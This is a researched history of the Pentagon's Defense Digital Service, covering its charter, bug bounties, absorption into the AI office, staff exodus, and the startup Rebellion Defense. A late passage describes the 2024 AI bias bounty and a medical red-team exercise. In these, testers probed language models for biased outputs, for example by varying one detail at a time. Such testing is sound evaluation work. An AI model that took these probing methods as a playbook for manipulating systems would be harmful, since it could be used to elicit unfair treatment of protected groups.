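# The legacy of the Defense Digital Service for Pentagon technology and AI adoption

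## What was the Defense Digital Service, and how did it become part of the Pentagon's AI office?

The Defense Digital Service (DDS) was a small team of technologists in the US Department of Defense from November 2015 until the spring of 2025. Defense Secretary Ash Carter founded it to bring engineers, designers and product managers from private companies into the Pentagon for short terms. They repaired failing systems and built new software for parts of the military that asked for help. In 2016 they started Hack the Pentagon, the federal government's first bug bounty, which paid outside hackers for reporting security flaws. In 2022 the Pentagon placed the team under its new central AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Three years later all 14 people still on the team decided to leave.

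DDS had about 70 people in 2019, in a department that employs millions. Its work could last only if others took it over. Much else in Pentagon technology changed over the same decade, so it is easy to give DDS too much credit.

### Founding and charter

Carter modeled the Defense Digital Service on the US Digital Service, a White House team that the Obama administration launched in August 2014 after the failed debut of HealthCare.gov, the government's health insurance website. He announced the Pentagon branch of that team in April 2015, in a lecture at Stanford University. According to the Department of Defense's *Carter Seeks Tech-sector Partnerships for Innovation*, he wanted the branch to take on the department's hardest IT and data problems. He said a first team was already in the Pentagon, working on the transfer of electronic health records to the Department of Veterans Affairs.

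DDS was formally founded on 18 November 2015. In a speech at George Washington University, Carter said that DDS would bring in people from the technology industry for a fixed period or a single project, as reported in Defense One's *Meet the Head of the Pentagon’s Agile New Digital Team* (2015). He introduced its first director, Chris Lynch, an entrepreneur and former Microsoft development manager who had come from the US Digital Service and started the job that day.

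Carter was thinking about recruitment as much as software. Garamone (2015) reported in *Carter Details Force of the Future Initiatives* that the speech set out his "Force of the Future" personnel reforms, which he thought the department needed to keep attracting the best people. In a later speech published by the Department of Defense, Carter counted DDS among the "on-ramps and off-ramps" that let talent move between the Pentagon and the technology sector.

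For its first year, DDS operated under memos from Carter. The Department of Defense's *Director, Defense Digital Service (DDS)* (2017), also known as Directive 5105.87, chartered it on 5 January 2017, fifteen days before the administration ended. The department amended the directive in December 2019. Under the amended text, the Secretary picked the director, who reported to the Secretary's immediate office and to the Deputy Secretary. The director chose projects in coordination with either of them, after consulting the offices affected. Heads of other offices had to give DDS access to their information and IT systems, as far as security rules and the law allowed, and ensure that the chosen projects went ahead without delay.

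DDS had less power over money and rules. It had to buy through a military department or another agency, and every other office kept its existing duties. If a department policy got in the way, the director could ask the office that had issued it to waive it. That office had four business days to decide. If it refused, it had to send its reasons in writing to the Secretary or the Deputy, who made the final decision. DDS had no authority to grant waivers itself, but two of its directors signed their own anyway, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Defense Digital Service Support of DoD Programs and Operations* (2024).

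The 2019 amendment also removed the director's duty to consult the head of the US Digital Service, the White House team that DDS had begun as a branch of. From then on, DDS answered only to the Pentagon.

### How an engagement worked

DDS used "engagement" for any work it did for another part of the department, from a quick fix to a year-long project. The DoD Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, gives the fullest description of how engagements worked. They normally began with a request from the Secretary's staff, a military service, a command or a defense agency, but DDS could start cybersecurity work on its own initiative.

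The team then put the request through three tests:

- Did it address a critical gap that endangered lives?
- Would it radically change the systems and processes that protect troops, secure the department's assets and keep it ahead of adversaries?
- Did DDS have people with the right skills?

A request that passed also had to fit one of four priorities: protecting troops, securing systems, responding to urgent problems, or countering advanced rival states.

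Read literally, the first test would have excluded some of DDS's best-known work, such as its help with military families' household moves. Brett Goldstein, who succeeded Lynch as director in 2019, described a looser standard that year in the Department of Defense's *Defense Digital Service Delivers Mission-Aligned Tech for DOD*. He considered whether a project could have an impact, whether it could be sustained, and whether someone in the department would own it in the long run. The auditors described the process as it stood during their review, which began in 2021, so the tests had probably become stricter by then. DDS revised them again in November 2023.

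After accepting a request, DDS chose the form of the work. In a discovery sprint, four to six people spent up to a month inside an organization, observed its technical and organizational problems, and wrote an in-depth report. A sprint could lead to a project, in which a team spent six months to a year building and delivering technology. Rapid response was for urgent problems and ended in a quick fix or a short report on possible solutions. DDS also lent out experts, called "tech navigators", to advise on matters such as complex purchases. In 2019, DDS was advising on JEDI, the department's planned cloud-computing contract.

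DDS gave the auditors a list of 92 engagements from November 2015 to July 2021. The auditors sorted 88 of them by type: 37 projects, 24 discovery sprints, 21 rapid responses and 6 advisory engagements. More than half, 49, came under the priority of securing systems.

DDS handed each prototype, an early working version, to the office that had asked for it and expected that office to run it. The office became responsible for further development, funding and maintenance, so the long-term result depended on an office that DDS did not control. The auditors write that most engagements ended with such a handover, but by their own count fewer than half were projects, the only type of engagement meant to build something. Either some of the quick fixes also counted as prototypes, or "most" is an overstatement.

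According to an account the Department of Defense published in 2019, DDS's first project dealt with the transfer of medical records. Flaws in software at the Department of Veterans Affairs were causing about 5 percent of health care requests to fail. DDS engineers correctly processed about 20,000 related documents so that veterans could get the care they needed, while also working on the software flaws. The time to transfer a record fell from three months to one day.

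Those are large gains from a small team, but the figures come from the Pentagon, which did not separate DDS's contribution from that of the veterans' department. The project also appears to be the one Carter mentioned in April 2015, seven months before DDS formally existed. If so, the US Digital Service deserves part of the credit.

DDS later built Move.mil, a website to help the roughly 450,000 military families who move each year manage the shipment of their belongings. According to Defense Digital Service's *Our Work*, the department has since made the site part of Military OneSource, its general support service for military families. DDS expected the site to save the military more than 3,000 weeks of lost working time a year. It also built an ammunition-ordering app for the 82nd Airborne Division, which was projected from early tests to save 8,900 soldier-hours a year.

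### DDS beside DIU and JAIC

Two other Pentagon offices had aims that overlapped with those of DDS and are easily confused with it. One is the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which finds commercial technology and has companies adapt it for military use. Carter announced it as Defense Innovation Unit Experimental in the same Stanford lecture where he announced the Pentagon's digital service branch. The Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Unit (DIU)* (2016) dates the department's formal founding memo for the unit to 2 July 2015. DIU is therefore a few months older than DDS, and neither grew out of the other.

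The department founded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) three years later, in June 2018, to develop AI and move it into operational use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). JAIC also coordinated AI projects across the department that cost more than $15 million a year. Its own large initiatives included predicting when equipment would need maintenance and using AI in disaster relief.

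| | DDS | DIU | JAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2015 | July 2015 | June 2018 |
| Task | Repair and build software for offices that ask for help | Find and test commercial technology for the military | Develop AI for military use and coordinate large AI projects |
| Staff | Mostly private-sector technologists on two-year terms, with some service members | At the start, military personnel and reservists living in Silicon Valley | A central AI staff, first under Air Force Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan |
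| Main tools | Its own engineers | Prototype agreements with companies | Department-wide AI initiatives; its own purchasing authority from August 2021 |
| First place in the hierarchy | Secretary's office | Outpost in Silicon Valley | Under the Chief Information Officer |
| Outcome | Moved under the CDAO in 2022; staff left in 2025 | Still a separate office | Replaced by the CDAO in 2022 |

A command with a broken scheduling system could borrow engineers from the Defense Digital Service to repair it, while the Defense Innovation Unit would look for a company to supply a better one.

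DIU's access to the Secretary was also better protected than DDS's. Senior officials reportedly felt that DIU lost influence while reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering, and Congress responded in the fiscal year 2024 defense act by requiring DIU's director to report directly to the Secretary. DDS's access rested on a Pentagon directive, which the department's own leaders could change.

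Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 reorganization of the department's technology offices affected DIU to some extent. Shanahan told Breaking Defense that he saw a "blurring of lines" between DIU, the CDAO and others, and expected friction. But DIU still works under its own name. In December 2026, it and the Space Force chose three companies to build prototypes for tactical command and control, according to DefenseScoop's *DIU, Space Force tap 3 companies for tactical C2 prototyping effort* (2026).

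### How much of DDS's work was AI

The DDS charter covers digital services in general and does not mention artificial intelligence. It promotes practices that apply to any kind of software: agile development (building in short, repeated steps), open-source methods, and DevSecOps (running security checks and operations alongside development).

DDS did some AI work. An audit by the DoD Office of Inspector General lists AI among the areas that DDS engagements covered, along with insider threats, the Global Positioning System, military pay and cybersecurity. But the department blacked out the names of the individual engagements before releasing the audit, so readers cannot tell how many involved AI or what they achieved.

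The clearest named example is Combee, which the Defense Digital Service (DDS) built as an experiment with AI "at the tactical edge", meaning close to the fighting. Combee uses a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, as an interface to existing equipment, so operators can control a machine in ordinary words and need less training in its jargon. DDS published no test results for it.

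Another project, Bastion, is a borderline case of AI. Planning which tanker aircraft refuels which other aircraft, and where, was largely manual and wasted fuel and time. DDS led a pilot project in the Indo-Pacific that used constraint optimization, a mathematical search for the best plan within fixed limits. This is automated planning, which doesn't necessarily involve a system that learns from data. DDS also worked on detecting and tracking hostile drones from 2020, after it took over a group called Rogue Squadron, but it presented this work as low-cost defensive equipment, not as AI.

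In 2021, according to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *Organization*, DDS also carried out an independent analysis with recommendations for the Chief Data Officer and for Advana, the Pentagon's central data and analytics program. That year, JAIC and the Chief Data Officer started a joint effort to bring data and AI to the military's regional and functional commands.

AI is therefore a minor part of DDS's publicly known work. The true share may be larger, since DDS kept the details of its internal technical assessments private. On present evidence, though, DDS was a software team that later became part of the Pentagon's AI office, not an early AI office itself.

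### Under the AI office

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks set out the change in a memo of 8 December 2021, attached to the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022). She wrote that the department had made progress with data, AI and digital tools in many separate places, but that "stronger alignment and synchronization are needed". From 1 February 2022, the new CDAO brought together JAIC, DDS, the Chief Data Officer's staff and Advana.

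Hicks treated the four differently. The CDAO became JAIC's legal successor, so JAIC ceased to exist. DDS kept its name and charter, but its director now reported to the Secretary through the head of the CDAO. For a time, DDS was called the Directorate for Digital Services. Most of the CDAO's new functions concerned data, analytics and AI. The function closest to DDS's old role was sending digital help quickly in a crisis.

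As part of the merger, Hicks also authorized the CDAO to request waivers under the DDS charter, with the same short deadline for an answer. This is one of the few powers of the AI office that demonstrably came from DDS. On 18 November 2024, Hicks approved a full charter for the CDAO, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), which canceled the DDS charter. The new charter's list of the CDAO's authorities does not include a special right to request waivers.

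In the new charter, DDS survived only as a "cadre of commercially experienced digital services experts" who would support the digital services that made data, analytics and AI possible, on projects the CDAO considered a priority. Under the old charter, DDS could take on almost any digital problem in the department. By the end of 2024, it had lost its founding document, its direct access to the Secretary and much of its freedom to choose its work.

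The service had also shrunk to a fifth of its 2019 size by April 2025. On 15 April, Chatterjee reported in Politico's *Pentagon's 'SWAT team of nerds' resigns en masse* that nearly all the staff were resigning under pressure from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting effort. Twelve of the 14 employees, including the director, Jennifer Hay, had applied for the government's deferred resignation program, which let employees give notice and stay on the payroll for some months. The other two were also leaving, according to SOFX's *Pentagon Defense Digital Service to Shut Down as Entire Staff Resigns* (2025).

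DOGE wanted to automate Pentagon operations and spread the use of AI, and Hay told Politico that her team had stayed so long because they expected to help, according to The Daily Beast's *Elite Pentagon Unit Resigns En Masse After Clashing With DOGE*. She said they were never given that role and instead had to choose whether to "die quickly" or "die slowly". Every employee Politico interviewed said they would have stayed had it not been for DOGE. One warned that work on countering drones and recruiting technical talent would stop.

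A Pentagon spokesperson replied that the CDAO would absorb the team's functions, but the CDAO was in a poor position to do so. Several of its other senior leaders left in the same months, and in DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart*, current and former officials described an office in crisis. A defense official told the outlet that many of the personnel changes were part of "continuous improvements" in how the office matched people to its work.

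In August 2025 the department moved the CDAO down a level, from the Deputy Secretary to the under secretary for research and engineering. The department said it wanted to bring AI research, engineering and deployment closer together. The Congressional Research Service calls the move "an effective demotion".

In September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, and on 13 November the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office (SIO). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that far surpass human abilities, and some experts called the government's usage more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). The change does not mark a technical milestone. Newsroom America's *Department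 of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), which relays the substance of the Pentagon's announcement, says existing programs and partnerships continue under the new name. The article mentions Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for command and intelligence, and the War Data Platform, but not DDS.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether anyone in the SIO still does what DDS did. In mid-2026 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's website listed deputies for warfighting, intelligence, enterprise systems and policy. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that after the renaming, the site named only the office's head, Cameron Stanley, and his principal deputy. When Vincent asked how the office was now organized, Pentagon spokespersons gave no updated information.

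## Did it make bug bounties normal at the Pentagon?

DDS made bug bounties normal at the Pentagon for as long as it had staff. The team ran more than 40 between 2016 and the end of 2023, and the department signed contracts that let any of its offices hold one. Since the staff left in 2025, the Pentagon has not made clear who organizes them. A sister program, run by a separate office, has lasted better. It accepts reports of security flaws year-round, normally without paying for them.

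### How a bug bounty works

Breaking into someone else's computer system is normally a crime, even if the intruder only wants to report a weakness. A bug bounty lifts that threat for certain people, systems and methods. At the Pentagon it usually went like this:

1. The office that owned a system agreed with DDS and a bounty company on what hackers could attack and how. These rules of engagement gave the hackers legal permission.
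2. The company recruited the hackers and, where the job required it, had their backgrounds checked.
3. The hackers looked for flaws and described each one in a report to the company.
4. The company sorted the reports, a step known as triage. It removed duplicates and false alarms and passed on the rest.
5. The company paid for each valid flaw that nobody had reported before.
6. The system's owner repaired the flaw.

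The CDAO's published guidance for system owners allowed four weeks for preparation once a contract was in place and four more for the bug hunt, followed by a review. An office also needed money, senior support and people who could fix the bugs.

### Resistance inside the department

Alex Romero ran security at the Defense Media Activity, the agency responsible for the websites in the first bounty. About seven months before that bounty, when DDS had barely formed, he asked his lawyers whether he could hold one. They called it a "horrible idea", he recalls in Fisher's (2021) oral history, *‘Drive It Like You Stole It’*.

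The lawyers had reason to worry. Lisa Wiswell, who managed Hack the Pentagon, describes a bounty as a legal tool for authorizing something that is "otherwise a felony". DDS also had to work out with the department's lawyers how to pay bounties, whether government employees could collect them and how to check participants' backgrounds, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*.

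The idea also went against military habit. The department's websites carried banners warning outsiders to keep away. Romero was responsible for the sites but not for the whole network behind them, and some colleagues feared that an invited hacker would use a website to get into other systems. He says his superiors told him to take part but also told him that the project didn't necessarily need to succeed. Some hackers were wary too, and suspected that the Pentagon wanted their names for a database. Using an outside company as the go-between helped ease that suspicion.

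The Pentagon agreed to a bug bounty because Secretary Carter backed it. Wiswell moved to DDS on loan because it had the authority to work out how to pay for a bounty and get a contract quickly. She drafted a memo for Carter to sign so she could show reluctant offices an order from him. On the advice of Katie Moussouris, then chief policy officer of the bounty company HackerOne, she also had the military's own cyber units test the systems first. The program won approval in January 2016, and the department signed a contract with HackerOne in March.

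### The 2016 pilot

Hack the Pentagon ran from 18 April to 12 May 2016 and covered five public websites, including defense.gov. The Department of Defense's *“Hack the Pentagon” Fact Sheet* (2016) gives these results:

| | |
|---|---|
| Registered participants | 1,410 |
| Time until the first report | 13 minutes |
| Reports | 1,189 |
| Valid and unique flaws | 138 |
| Total cost | $150,000, about half of it paid to hackers |

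Only about 250 of the participants sent in a report, according to the U.S. Digital Service. DDS held daily calls with everyone involved, and a repair team stood by to fix flaws almost as soon as reports came in. The department says it fixed all 138 flaws.

About 12 percent of the reports were valid and unique, so HackerOne had to sort through eight or nine reports for every flaw the department could use. Each of those flaws cost about $1,090, and roughly half of that went to the hackers.

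Officials compared this with the price of a conventional audit, which the department estimated at more than $1 million. Nobody commissioned the audit, so its actual cost and findings are unknown. The $150,000 was the cost of the contract and apparently left out the time of the government's own lawyers, managers and repair staff, though an audit would have needed some of that time too, especially for repairs. To match the pilot's cost per flaw, a $1 million audit would have had to find about 920 flaws, which seems unlikely on five websites. The bounty was probably cheaper, but the pilot isn't enough to establish by how much.

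The flaws that earlier tests had missed are better evidence. Romero's side had already run penetration tests, in which hired experts attack a system, because it didn't want outsiders to embarrass it. "We thought we were pretty good, but it turns out we weren't," he says. This shows that the department's usual checks were not enough, but it doesn't prove that a crowd beats an audit, since a second search of any kind might have found more flaws.

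### From one bounty to more than 40

After the pilot, Carter told DDS to write a policy for reporting flaws at any time, extend bounties to the rest of the department, and draft purchasing guidance. In October 2016 the department hired two companies that any of its offices could use. HackerOne covered public websites, and Synack covered sensitive internal systems, which it opened only to closely vetted hackers. The stated aim was to "normalize" the approach, according to MilitarySpot's *DoD Announces Hack the Pentagon Follow-Up Initiative* (2016). Bugcrowd later joined as a third company.

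The Army held its first bounty that winter. Hack the Air Force followed in May and June 2017 and was the first to admit some hackers from outside the United States. One of its highest earners was a 17-year-old American who reported 30 flaws, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Hacking the Pentagon*. The Marine Corps joined in August 2018, as Bisson (2018) reported in *‘Hack the Marine Corps’ Bug Bounty Program Announced by DoD*. DDS also extended bounties beyond websites, and its material for system owners gives the F-15 fighter as an example of a system tested in person.

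In July 2022 DDS, HackerOne and the DoD Cyber Crime Center tried paying for reports of flaws in any of the department's publicly accessible systems. The program, Hack U.S., lasted a week and paid only for serious flaws. The organizers wanted to learn whether the department could pay for reports all the time, according to Security Magazine (2022). HackerOne's *Announcing the Results of Hack U.S.* counts 648 reports from 267 hackers, 139 of whom were new to the Pentagon's reporting program. The department paid $75,000 in bounties and $35,000 in bonuses and awards. It could act on 349 of the reports, or 54 percent, compared with 12 percent in the pilot. The two percentages may not be comparable, because the pilot's count left out duplicates and HackerOne doesn't explain what it counted as actionable.

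The CDAO's *Continuous Bounty* (2023) describes a bounty that DDS began on its own websites in December 2023 and planned to last a year. Bugcrowd ran it with invited hackers, who could also be assigned to search all of the department's public systems for one newly discovered critical flaw in less than 72 hours.

By then DDS had overseen more than 40 bounties, which uncovered more than 2,100 flaws, DefenseScoop reported. The figure of about 1,400 hackers in the same official tally is almost certainly too low, because the pilot alone had that many and the U.S. Digital Service had already counted more than 2,000 in 2017.

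There is little public evidence about the bounties after the resignations. In August 2026 the CDAO's *Hack the Pentagon* web page still listed DDS as the organizer, with a DDS email address for new requests and no mention of a successor. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new bounty since spring 2025. That is only weak evidence that the bounties have stopped, because the department held some of them privately and its offices could hire the bounty companies directly.

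### The program that outgrew the bounties

The idea of a permanent reporting channel came up during preparations for the pilot. Alex Rice of HackerOne recalls asking what would happen if a hacker found a flaw outside the five websites. Without a policy, reporting it could mean admitting to a crime. HackerOne offered to add a channel for such reports, and in November 2016 the department adopted its first vulnerability disclosure policy.

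The DoD Cyber Crime Center runs the resulting program and says it began as an extension of Hack the Pentagon. By October 2022 the center was running it without DDS, according to the CDAO's *Hack the Pentagon For Security Researchers* (2022). By April 2026 hackers had submitted 59,698 reports, and the center had processed 33,086 that the department could act on, according to the center's *Bug Bytes April 2026* (2026).

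That is more than 15 times the number of flaws from DDS's bounties up to 2023, and the hackers were normally unpaid. The comparison somewhat favors the disclosure program, which never closes and covers hundreds of thousands of public systems, while a bounty can pay vetted people to concentrate on one sensitive system. Still, the disclosure program is now by far the larger of the two, and it did not depend on DDS's staff and continued after they resigned. The center was taking bids for a new reporting platform until January 2026, according to Sweetspot's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program (VDP) Enterprise Management System (EMS)*.

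The center also offers the service to defense contractors, who received 231 reports in 2025, of which 128 were actionable, according to the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Myte Byte*. In 2016 the department wanted to use its purchasing rules to encourage contractors to open their systems to testing. The contractor program serves a similar purpose, though it is still far smaller than the department's own.

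Civilian agencies took up both ideas. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, held its first bounty in May 2017, and the Justice Department published guidance for agencies that wanted a disclosure policy. HackerOne credited the Pentagon with setting the example, though it had a commercial interest in promoting such programs. But the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Department’s Vulnerability Reporting and Resolution Program* (2025) found the department's program "not fully effective".

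### What bounties miss

The pilot's rules let hackers test only public websites, not the internal networks or weapons that an enemy would most want to reach. Later bounties covered more, but sensitive systems require vetted hackers, and vetting reduces the large number of participants that makes bounties attractive.

The rules also usually forbid hackers who obtain a login credential or access token from using it to go further into the network. A bounty can therefore reveal a way in without showing how far an attacker could get. Moussouris remembers participants who wanted to keep going, and a few times she and others had to talk someone out of it.

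System owners who were nervous sometimes offered hackers a copy of the system instead of the live one. The CDAO advised against this in its guidance because, in its experience, the copies always differed from the original. Owners ended up paying for flaws that the live system didn't have, and hackers could miss real ones.

Finding a flaw also doesn't stop programmers from making the same mistake elsewhere. But Melissa Vice, who directed the disclosure program during Hack U.S., said that patterns in the reports would let the department deal with root causes. The most common problem in Hack U.S. was information disclosure, meaning that a system reveals data it should keep private. It was still among the leading weaknesses in the program's monthly report in April 2026, almost four years later. The program covers so many systems that this doesn't prove the department failed to use what it learned.

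Vice and others never presented bounties as a replacement for ordinary security work. The DoD Cyber Crime Center calls its hackers one part of "defense-in-depth", the practice of using several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses. There is good evidence that bounties work as one of those layers.

### From websites to chatbots

In July 2023 the CDAO began looking for a company to run "bias bounties", which would pay people for finding unfair behavior in AI systems. The department wanted the bounties to be similar to Hack the Pentagon, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon looking for contractors to set up AI ‘bias bounty’ programs* (2023).

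The first bias bounty ran from 29 January to 27 February 2024 and was open to the public. In chats, participants gave made-up but plausible military tasks to Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta that is now several generations old. They had to show that it favored or disadvantaged a group that US law protects, such as one defined by race, sex or age. Prizes totaled $24,000, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024).

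The winner, who writes as securingdev, describes the contest in *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*. The first 35 people to produce five valid findings went on to a final round, where most of the money went to the top three. He submitted 150 findings. When he asked the model to choose between companies and included details about their chief executives, it regularly chose those led by men with traditionally Anglo-Saxon names. In one test, it chose the same three of five people ten times in a row. This repetition doesn't prove bias, because a model may give the same answer to the same question. His stronger method was to change only one detail at a time.

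He found the judging inconsistent. Reviewers rejected findings in which the model hedged with words such as "might" or "likely", and sometimes gave no reason beyond saying that the client saw no bias. A hacker can usually demonstrate a flaw in a website by getting in, but the judges of the bias bounty had no settled list of what counted, and the company running it changed some rules before the final. Bias is also harder to fix than a website flaw. The winner thought that hidden instructions to the model cannot remove a bias that comes from its training data.

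The CDAO's next known exercise dropped the prize money, as far as published accounts show. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts volunteered to test three language models on summarizing patient notes and giving medical advice. Using fictional cases, they recorded over 800 possible flaws and biases, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025). The department did not name the models or say how many findings held up, so the 800 is more comparable to the Hack the Pentagon pilot's 1,189 reports than to its 138 valid flaws. It planned to turn the results into standard tests for future products and write a playbook for other offices to run their own exercises. No later round appears to be public, nor do any results from a second bias bounty that the CDAO promised in 2024.

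DDS had a small part in the first of these exercises, the bias bounty. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division led it and bought it through the CDAO's own purchasing program, while DDS "advised", according to the announcement reprinted in MilitarySpot's *CDAO Launches First DoD AI Bias Bounty* (2024). Bugcrowd, which helped run it, was already working on DDS's continuous bounty. Accounts of the medical exercise don't mention DDS, and only the general idea seems to have carried over to it.

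### Who deserves the credit

Facebook, Twitter and other companies were paying for bug reports before DDS existed, and HackerOne had made a business of organizing bounty programs. Moussouris had also been briefing Pentagon officials on the subject for years by then. Romero had tried to start a bounty on his own, and he gives much of the credit for the pilot to Wiswell and her colleague Charley Snyder, who both came from the Pentagon's policy staff.

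DDS added the power to get a bounty program approved and running. Lawyers turned Romero down in 2015, and within months the department approved the same idea with DDS and the Secretary behind it, which is about as close to a before-and-after test as this history offers. Carter's signature may have mattered more than the team did. But DDS also found a way to pay the hackers, got the contract signed and then spent seven years persuading other offices to follow. Bounties were spreading so fast in private industry that some federal agency would probably have tried one before long, even without DDS. It is much less likely that the Pentagon would have been first, or that the first would have come as early as 2016.

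## What became of its hiring model and its people?

The government still hires technologists for short terms, but it did so before DDS existed, and it is hard to say how much the team influenced later programs. The best-known venture by a DDS alumnus is Rebellion Defense, an AI company that the team's first director co-founded in 2019. Investors valued it at $1.15 billion in 2021, but its known contracts were worth far less. A radar company now uses its name.

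### The tour of duty

DDS hired most of its staff for two-year tours of duty, with an option of two more years, after which they would normally return to private industry. It hired them through the excepted service, the part of the federal workforce that agencies can fill without the usual competitive ranking of applicants. Federal rules cap such fellowship-style appointments at four years, which matches the length of two DDS terms.

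DDS offered recruits unusual problems and a chance to do work that mattered, rather than high pay. The regular federal pay scale stopped at $166,500 in 2019, while a senior engineer at a large technology company could earn more than twice that in salary and stock. Chris Lynch, its first director, had no real connection to the military or government before he joined. In Nextgov's *Defense Tech Startup Led by Former Government Leaders Reaches $1 Billion Valuation*, he calls his years there a "delightful, unexpected, and oftentimes, very difficult detour". He says engineers rarely knew how much they could contribute to the military's work, and rarely got the chance.

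The case for short terms is that engineers who come straight from a software company and leave after two years know current tools and can tell a general that a system is broken, because their careers don't depend on Pentagon managers. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who then led a Pentagon advisory board, told Congress in April 2018 that DDS should grow to hundreds of people.

Short terms also have drawbacks. People take knowledge with them when they leave, and DDS lost some of its records that way. An engineer who will soon need a job in industry may also be tempted to favor a future employer. The same suspicion came up in the dispute over the JEDI cloud contract.

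### Programs that look similar

A later program that resembles DDS may have copied the older US Digital Service, or neither.

The Army and Air Force digital services most closely resembled DDS. They were small software teams inside the military, and their founders had DDS as an example. The shared name is little evidence of DDS's influence, since DDS had borrowed it too.

The Office of Personnel Management launched a larger effort, the US Tech Force, in December 2025 to place about 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for two years. The same administration had pushed out DDS's last staff eight months earlier. Like DDS, the Tech Force hires for a fixed term, but it recruits mainly people early in their careers, while DDS wanted experienced engineers who could take charge of a failing project. The Tech Force also serves the whole government, so its more obvious ancestor is the US Digital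 Service.

Detachment 201 has less in common with DDS. In June 2025 the Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. They advise part-time and keep their civilian careers, whereas a DDS engineer left a company to work for the government. This makes the risk of divided loyalties greater, because some of their employers sell to the military. The Army presented the detachment as a way to serve without leaving a career, not as a revival of DDS.

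All these programs also respond to a concern that predates DDS. By the early 2000s, people in both the Pentagon and Silicon Valley saw an urgent need to repair relations, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), and China's technological progress added to the alarm. Sankar was still calling for technology and defense to reunite in an October 2024 essay, months before he joined the military.

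### The founding of Rebellion Defense

Lynch left DDS in April 2019 and launched Rebellion Defense that summer with Nicole Camarillo and Oliver Lewis. Jonathan Guyer wrote in *The American Prospect* that the founders modeled the company on DDS, where "many of them had worked". Of the three, Nextgov identifies only Lynch as a former DDS employee. Camarillo had been chief strategist of US Army Cyber Command, and Lewis had been deputy director of the UK's Government Digital Service. Both had worked closely with Lynch.

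The early executives Guyer names came from other parts of the Pentagon. Bob Daigle had run its cost assessment office, and Tony Ierardi had been a lieutenant general on the Joint Staff. Ash Carter was an adviser. Some of the engineers may have come from DDS, but Guyer doesn't identify any.

Rebellion did inherit DDS's style. DDS had a plaque reading "Rebel Alliance" on its door, and Rebellion continued the *Star Wars* theme. It also tried to recruit the same people. In Defense One's *Pentagon’s Former Top Hacker Wants His Startup to Inject Some Silicon Valley*, Lewis says Rebellion wanted to compete with Microsoft and Netflix for computer science graduates. Lynch says the company would pay for its own product development so it could choose what to build, much as DDS had chosen its projects.

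But an office that wanted help from DDS didn't have to buy a product, and the Secretary's backing helped DDS gain access. Rebellion had to find a customer with a budget and then get through purchasing rules that Lynch called "very complex".

Rebellion raised $63 million in 2019, $13 million more than its founders had hoped for, and Schmidt joined its board. The founders described the company to investors as "an unconstrained 'Project Maven'", referring to the Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google had declined to renew its Maven contract after employees protested. Rebellion would hire people who wanted that kind of work.

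It developed two main products, Iris, which gathers data from many sources to help commanders detect and track threats, and Nova, which automatically tests computer networks for weaknesses. The company had more than 60 employees in 2020, according to GeekWire, and about 160 in September 2021, when it announced that it had raised more than $150 million at the $1.15 billion valuation.

### Small contracts and a damaging investigation

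In December 2022 Guyer published a second, harsher article, Vox's *Inside the chaos at Washington’s most connected military tech startup* (2022). He based it on interviews with seven former employees, who spoke anonymously, and on contract records. It describes four small pieces of government work:

| Work | Value | What happened, according to Vox |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzing captured enemy material for Project Maven | $700,000 | Rebellion stopped, two former employees said |
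| Coloring satellite images for a project related to Maven | $650,000 | Still under way in late 2022 |
| Similar image work for JAIC | $600,000 | The experiment failed and the Pentagon ended it, a former official said; Rebellion disputes this |
| Modernizing surveillance systems for Special Operations Command | $633,600 | A small share of a larger contract |

Rebellion had pledged to spend five to six times the first contract's value on the work, hoping it would lead to more. Former employees said the developers were frustrated by the terms and by how little data they could use.

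In 2022 Rebellion won about $5.5 million in public US military contracts. Its valuation was about 200 times that year's known military sales, and contracting experts told Vox that it would eventually need about $100 million in government work to justify that valuation. BigBear, an AI company with similar funding, had about $16 million in government work. Rebellion's true sales were probably higher, because public figures leave out classified contracts and foreign customers, but the company would not name its customers.

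The former employees also criticized the products. One said Rebellion had no real AI products, and another said it used AI but none of it was valuable. But three said Nova worked, and the Air Force, Special Operations Command and the Naval Postgraduate School had bought licenses. Two said the military was not using any Rebellion product in the field. Some alleged that colleagues had shared classified material in unsecured chat channels and documents.

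Rebellion replied that it "strictly complies" with government rules, that all its products had paying customers and that it was growing rapidly. It disputed the claim about use in the field. It answered the charge that management punished dissent by citing an anonymous survey in which 70 percent of employees said they felt free to speak their minds. That is a weak defense, since almost a third did not say so.

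Vox also reported that the median employee had stayed about a year, less than a tour at DDS. But many employees could not have been there much longer, because the company had grown from about 160 people to 300 in the previous year.

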